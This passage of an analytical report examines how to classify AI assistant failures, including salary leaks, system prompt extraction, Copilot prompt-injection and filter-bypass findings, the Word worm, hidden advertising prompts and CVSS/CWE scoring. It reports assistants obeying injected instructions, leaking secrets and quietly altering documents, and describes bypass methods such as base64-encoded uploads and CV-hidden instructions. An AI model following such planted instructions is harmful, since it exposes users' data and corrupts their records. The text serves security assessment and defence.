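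| Background check sent to a manager | Yes, if the manager was not allowed to read it | Yes, to the candidate | Probably no vulnerability | Inappropriate flow | Failure to check the recipient | Breach, or more disclosure than necessary |
| Memorised phone number | Only if it was not public | Perhaps, from unwanted calls | Depends on how confidential it was | Depends on the terms on which it was shared | Mostly beyond their controls | Covered, even if public |
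| System prompt | Only if it contains a secret | Rarely | Usually no vulnerability | No verdict | Failure only if someone put a secret in it | No verdict, unless it contains personal data |
| Invented home address | No | Yes, to the person named or whoever lives there | Content problem | No clear verdict | No leak | Probably a breach of the accuracy rule |
| Insult | No | Yes, to the user | Content problem | No verdict | No leak | Usually no verdict |

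All four views condemn the salary leak, and none treats the insult as a leak.

These approaches disagree about the background check because they focus on different people. A vendor would ask whether the recruiter's account opened anything it shouldn't have, and it didn't. For system designers, and under contextual integrity and the law, the answer depends on the manager who received the report. Designers would object only if the manager wasn't on the report's list of permitted readers. If the manager was on the list by mistake, they would find no fault, but the message would still break the recruiter's promise of confidentiality.

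Vendors consider how confidential a phone number was, while the law covers it whether or not it was confidential. Contextual integrity falls between these positions, because someone who puts a number on a business website has agreed to calls from customers but perhaps not to everything else a stranger might do with it. Designers can do little about a number stored in the model itself.

The invented address is clearly a problem only under the law. Vendors class it as a hallucination, and contextual integrity doesn't apply because no real information has flowed. A company that considered only whether the output was a security failure would close the case, even if strangers were turning up at somebody's home because of it.

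### A system prompt with and without a password

Published positions on system prompts seem to contradict one another. Microsoft states that extracting a service's system prompt is not a vulnerability, whatever the method, and its Copilot bounty rules list attempts to do so among reports that typically earn no reward. Google's 2023 criteria accepted reports of extracted prompts only if the text contained sensitive information. OWASP ranks exposure of hidden context among its ten main risks, and OpenAI accepts reports of models that reveal proprietary information about their reasoning.

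Most of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in what each company means to keep secret. Microsoft has chosen not to rely on its prompts staying secret, so a user who reads one gets nothing Microsoft was protecting. OpenAI wants to protect its models' reasoning, presumably because a competitor could train a model on it. A user who extracts that reasoning has therefore obtained data without authorisation. OWASP writes for developers, whose prompts may contain secrets that should not be there.

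Some disagreement remains over details that are not secret but would help an attacker, such as the names of an assistant's tools. Microsoft's rule makes no exception for them. OWASP's entry covers them, although TecnetOne reports that OWASP also notes that attackers can work out many of an assistant's rules by talking to it. If an attacker could reconstruct a list of such details in an afternoon, leaking it helps them little, and we would not count the leak as a security effect on its own.

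A password changes the answer. Suppose the personnel assistant recites one of these three prompts to an ordinary employee.

| The prompt contains | What the employee gains | Security effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on tone and a ban on discussing pay | Nothing of use | No |
| A working password for the payroll database | Access to every salary | Yes |
| An instruction to treat anyone who gives a certain code as an HR manager | The ability to pass as an HR manager | Yes |

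SecureFlag describes a case like the last one, in which a support chatbot's prompt contains the code for premium customers and an attacker uses the code to impersonate them. Hiding the prompt better would not fix the flaw, because the software would still trust anyone who guessed the code.

If the prompt contained a password, the company has to change it in the payroll system, because anyone who has already copied it could still use it after it is deleted from the prompt. An engineer should also check whether the password in the model's output works, because a model asked for a password may invent one that doesn't give access to anything.

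MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the prompt injection entry in a widely used catalogue of software flaws, gives the example of a joke-telling agent with a secret token in its prompt. When a user asks what it has been told about the secret, the agent tells a joke and then reveals the token. MITRE first suggests instructing the model to refuse such requests, which it says reduces the risk significantly. That looks optimistic, since Fairoze and colleagues recovered numbers from models that had refused every direct request. MITRE also suggests keeping the token out of the prompt, which is much safer.

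### The Copilot reports that Microsoft declined

In early 2026, the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Microsoft Copilot that Microsoft had refused to treat as vulnerabilities. According to TecnetOne, Russell made Copilot reveal its system prompt through both direct and indirect prompt injection. He got banned file types past the upload filter by converting them to base64, which represents any file as letters, digits and a few symbols, and then rebuilding them inside the session. He also ran commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

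Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", as quoted by the blog HackingPassion. It said the findings crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorised data or extra privileges. Some experts sided with Microsoft on different grounds, arguing that confusing data with instructions is a known limitation of language models. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs, and that Microsoft could therefore have prevented the problem with better checks.

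A behaviour can be a known limitation of all models and still have a security effect if an attacker can use it to take somebody's data. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes one such attack, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. A single link could hijack a user's Copilot session and send out private data, which according to HackingPassion included conversation history and recently accessed files. Reprompt also depended on Copilot following instructions it should have ignored, but it gave the attacker another person's data.

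The comparison with Claude is good evidence that Copilot could have refused, but it doesn't settle the question either, because Russell still had to show that somebody gained something when Copilot didn't refuse. HackingPassion adds that Microsoft made Claude models available by default in Copilot for most business customers on 7 January. If a change of model stopped Russell's tricks, each user would still be permitted to see the same data.

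On the security question, Microsoft's decision looks right for what Russell is reported to have shown:

- Nobody has reported a secret in the system prompt.
- A user who rebuilds a banned file in their own isolated session could have opened it on their own computer. The bypass would matter if the file could reach other people, or if an employer relied on the filter to keep certain files away from Copilot.
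- Copilot's Linux environment exists to run code, so running commands there is not a new power unless they reach something outside it, as the ChatGPT container did through DNS, or gain higher privileges.

The line is harder to draw when commands run with higher privileges. Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* (2025) describes how the Dutch company Eye Security could run commands at system level in the sandbox of Copilot's business version, a flaw Microsoft has since fixed.

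Microsoft's point about the user's own session is weakest for indirect prompt injection, where the user is the likely victim. Microsoft (2025) says this technique can have several kinds of security impact, and that data theft is among the most widely demonstrated. Russell demonstrated indirect injection but did not show that it could be used to steal data. A vendor may reasonably decline to pay for such a report but would be unwise to discard it, because another researcher may find a way to steal data with the same technique.

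### When one session affects another

Microsoft's Copilot bounty typically pays nothing for prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker. This makes sense if the effects end with the session, but software often saves what a model writes, so the effects can last longer.

In July 2026 the researcher Håkon Måløy described an attack that spreads through Word files. Hidden text in one document could make Copilot quietly alter a report and copy that text into the finished file, which could then affect the next document (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*). Microsoft made two fixes, but neither removed the underlying flaw. Måløy had given Microsoft 90 days before publication and extended the period twice (En Klype Salt, 2026, *Context Collapse, Part 3*).

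Suppose the personnel assistant drafts a pay review from an infected document and changes a department's budget from £500,000 to £400,000. No data has leaked, and Microsoft's severity table has no rating for text that an attacker has merely influenced. But the attacker has altered a document they had no permission to edit. Security engineers would call this a loss of *integrity*, the property that only authorised people can change data.

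Advertising is a less clear case. Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The user chose to click, and the company learned nothing about them. But if the instruction stayed in memory, the company would have lasting influence, without the user's agreement, over answers about health or money, which is enough for a modest security effect. Biased text that affects only the requested summary is closer to ordinary advertising.

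### When another program acts on the text

Text that is harmless on a screen can do damage when software treats it as an instruction. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers products that pass a model's output to other programs without checking it properly. For example, a web page that inserts a model's answer into its HTML without escaping it may run a script hidden in the answer.

In October 2026, Amazon fixed a more serious flaw in Kiro Web, a service in which AI agents write software. According to a record reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a stranger could run commands in a user's hosted development environment if an agent repeated certain crafted content back to that user. This happened only with particular models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 or GLM-5. A filter for insults or personal data would probably have passed the text, because the danger came from how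 the service processed it.

The other program may also make a decision about someone. Google's 2023 criteria accepted prompt injection into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims. For example, a hidden instruction in a CV may earn it a high score. A recruiter who reads the CV may ignore the score, but if the software automatically invites everyone above a threshold, the candidate gets an interview, possibly in place of someone else. A tester therefore has to follow the output to the last program that acts on it.

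### Leaks that happen rarely

A low leak rate can make a repair less urgent, but it doesn't change the kind of failure. An employee who is shown someone else's salary in only one of a hundred attempts still learns it.

Rare leaks are harder to find. MITRE advises running the same test several times and repeating it whenever the model changes. If each attempt leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the number of attempts *n* needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak is:

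*n* ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − *p*)

To have a 95% chance of seeing a leak at least once, a tester needs 5 attempts if it happens half the time, 29 if it happens one time in ten, and 299 if it happens one time in a hundred. Leaks in simulated offices were concentrated in particular tasks, so trying many different requests is probably better than repeating one request 299 times.

### Scoring the salary leak

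The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) is the standard way to rate the severity of a flaw, on a scale from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 is the latest, but many records, including EchoLeak's, still use version 3.1. Under version 3.1, an analyst rates how an attacker would exploit the flaw and how this would affect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each rating has a fixed weight in the score.

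Suppose any employee can obtain any colleague's salary by asking the personnel assistant.

| What CVSS asks | Answer for the salary leak | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low, because asking is enough | 0.77 |
| What privileges does it need? | Low, an ordinary staff account | 0.62 |
| Must another user do something? | No | 0.85 |
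| Does it affect systems beyond the flawed one? | No | none; selects the formula |
| Effect on confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Effect on integrity and availability | None | 0 |

The first four weights give a measure of how easy the flaw is to exploit, and the confidentiality weight gives its impact:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

The sum is about 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5, or Medium. If the employee could obtain only one unremarkable salary, the effect on confidentiality would be Low and the score would be 4.3. If the leak happened only occasionally, an assessor might rate the attack complexity High, which would lower the original 6.5 to 5.3. Attack complexity has only two settings, so a leak that occurs once in three attempts could get the same score as one that occurs once in a thousand.

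Severity scoring also leaves room for judgement. GCVE's record of EchoLeak shows a score of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both agreed on how easy the attack was and how badly it affected confidentiality. Microsoft also judged that the flaw affected systems beyond the vulnerable one, which alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6. It also found a small effect on integrity, which brings the score to 9.3. It isn't obvious who is right about whether the flaw affected other systems, because Copilot, the mailbox and the company's files can be seen as one service or as several.

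Microsoft's severity labels do not always follow the CVSS score. According to Dark Reading, the company labelled another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, critical even though its CVSS score was 6.5, the same as the salary leak's. An attacker could use SearchLeak to read emails containing security codes and password reset links, and might then get into other accounts. The highest CVSS setting for confidentiality is High, regardless of what the stolen text gives access to or how many people it describes.

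The background check fits CVSS less well, because CVSS assumes an attacker and the manager only opened an email. The invented address does not fit at all, because it has no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability and so scores 0. ChatGPT's false story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered his sons would also score 0.

Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, accepts that CVSS suits a chatbot that reveals another customer's order, but argues that it doesn't suit one that produces hateful language. Hateful text in the marketing for a children's book does far more damage than the same text on an internal page, and CVSS was not designed to measure that damage. Barlow recommends a separate severity table for such harms, written with each client and based on the client's worst cases. Barlow's employer, the bug-bounty platform Intigriti, sells this service, but the argument doesn't depend on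 that. The larger problem is that such a table may again overlook people who are not the client's customers, such as a stranger who lives at an address the model invented.

### Finding a category in CWE

CVSS rates a flaw's severity, while MITRE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (CWE) classifies its cause. Records of individual vulnerabilities, each with its own CVE number, usually name a CWE entry.

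MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers products that fail to check a model's output against "the intended security, content, or privacy policy". Read literally, this definition would include the background check and even the insult. But MITRE discourages using the entry for real vulnerabilities, because people often misread it and it may change. It advises looking first for a longer-established cause, such as code injection when software runs a model's output as a program.

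GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists only three vulnerabilities under this entry, with CVSS scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 3.0. In one, a plugin for the chat software Mattermost failed to enforce permissions, so users could tell when others had read a channel. That seems to have little to do with checking a model's output and may be an example of the misreading that worries MITRE.

MITRE allows the prompt-injection entry, CWE-1427, to be used for real vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CWE 1427* includes a flaw in GitLab, a service for software developers, that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. But the entry's possible consequences range from racial slurs to running an attacker's code, so the category alone doesn't show whether a flaw had a security effect. Counting only CWE-1427 records would also miss some prompt injections, such as EchoLeak, whose record uses CWE-74, a much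 broader entry for injection attacks.

The salary leak can be classified without an AI-specific category. MITRE's *CWE-1448*, published in April 2026, lists 17 weaknesses found in AI products, 13 of which are also common in ordinary software. One of those 13 is missing authorisation, which describes an assistant that opens a salary file without checking who asked. Minutes from the CVE Board, which oversees CVE numbering, similarly record the view that most AI issues arise in applications rather than in models.

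A serious leak may have no CVE number. OpenAI (2025) does not assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks or hallucinations, and it generally does not assign them to faults on its own servers. The server exclusion probably explains why the ChatGPT flaw that let strangers read Gmail messages had none. EchoLeak was also a fault on the vendor's servers, but Microsoft chose to publish a number for it.
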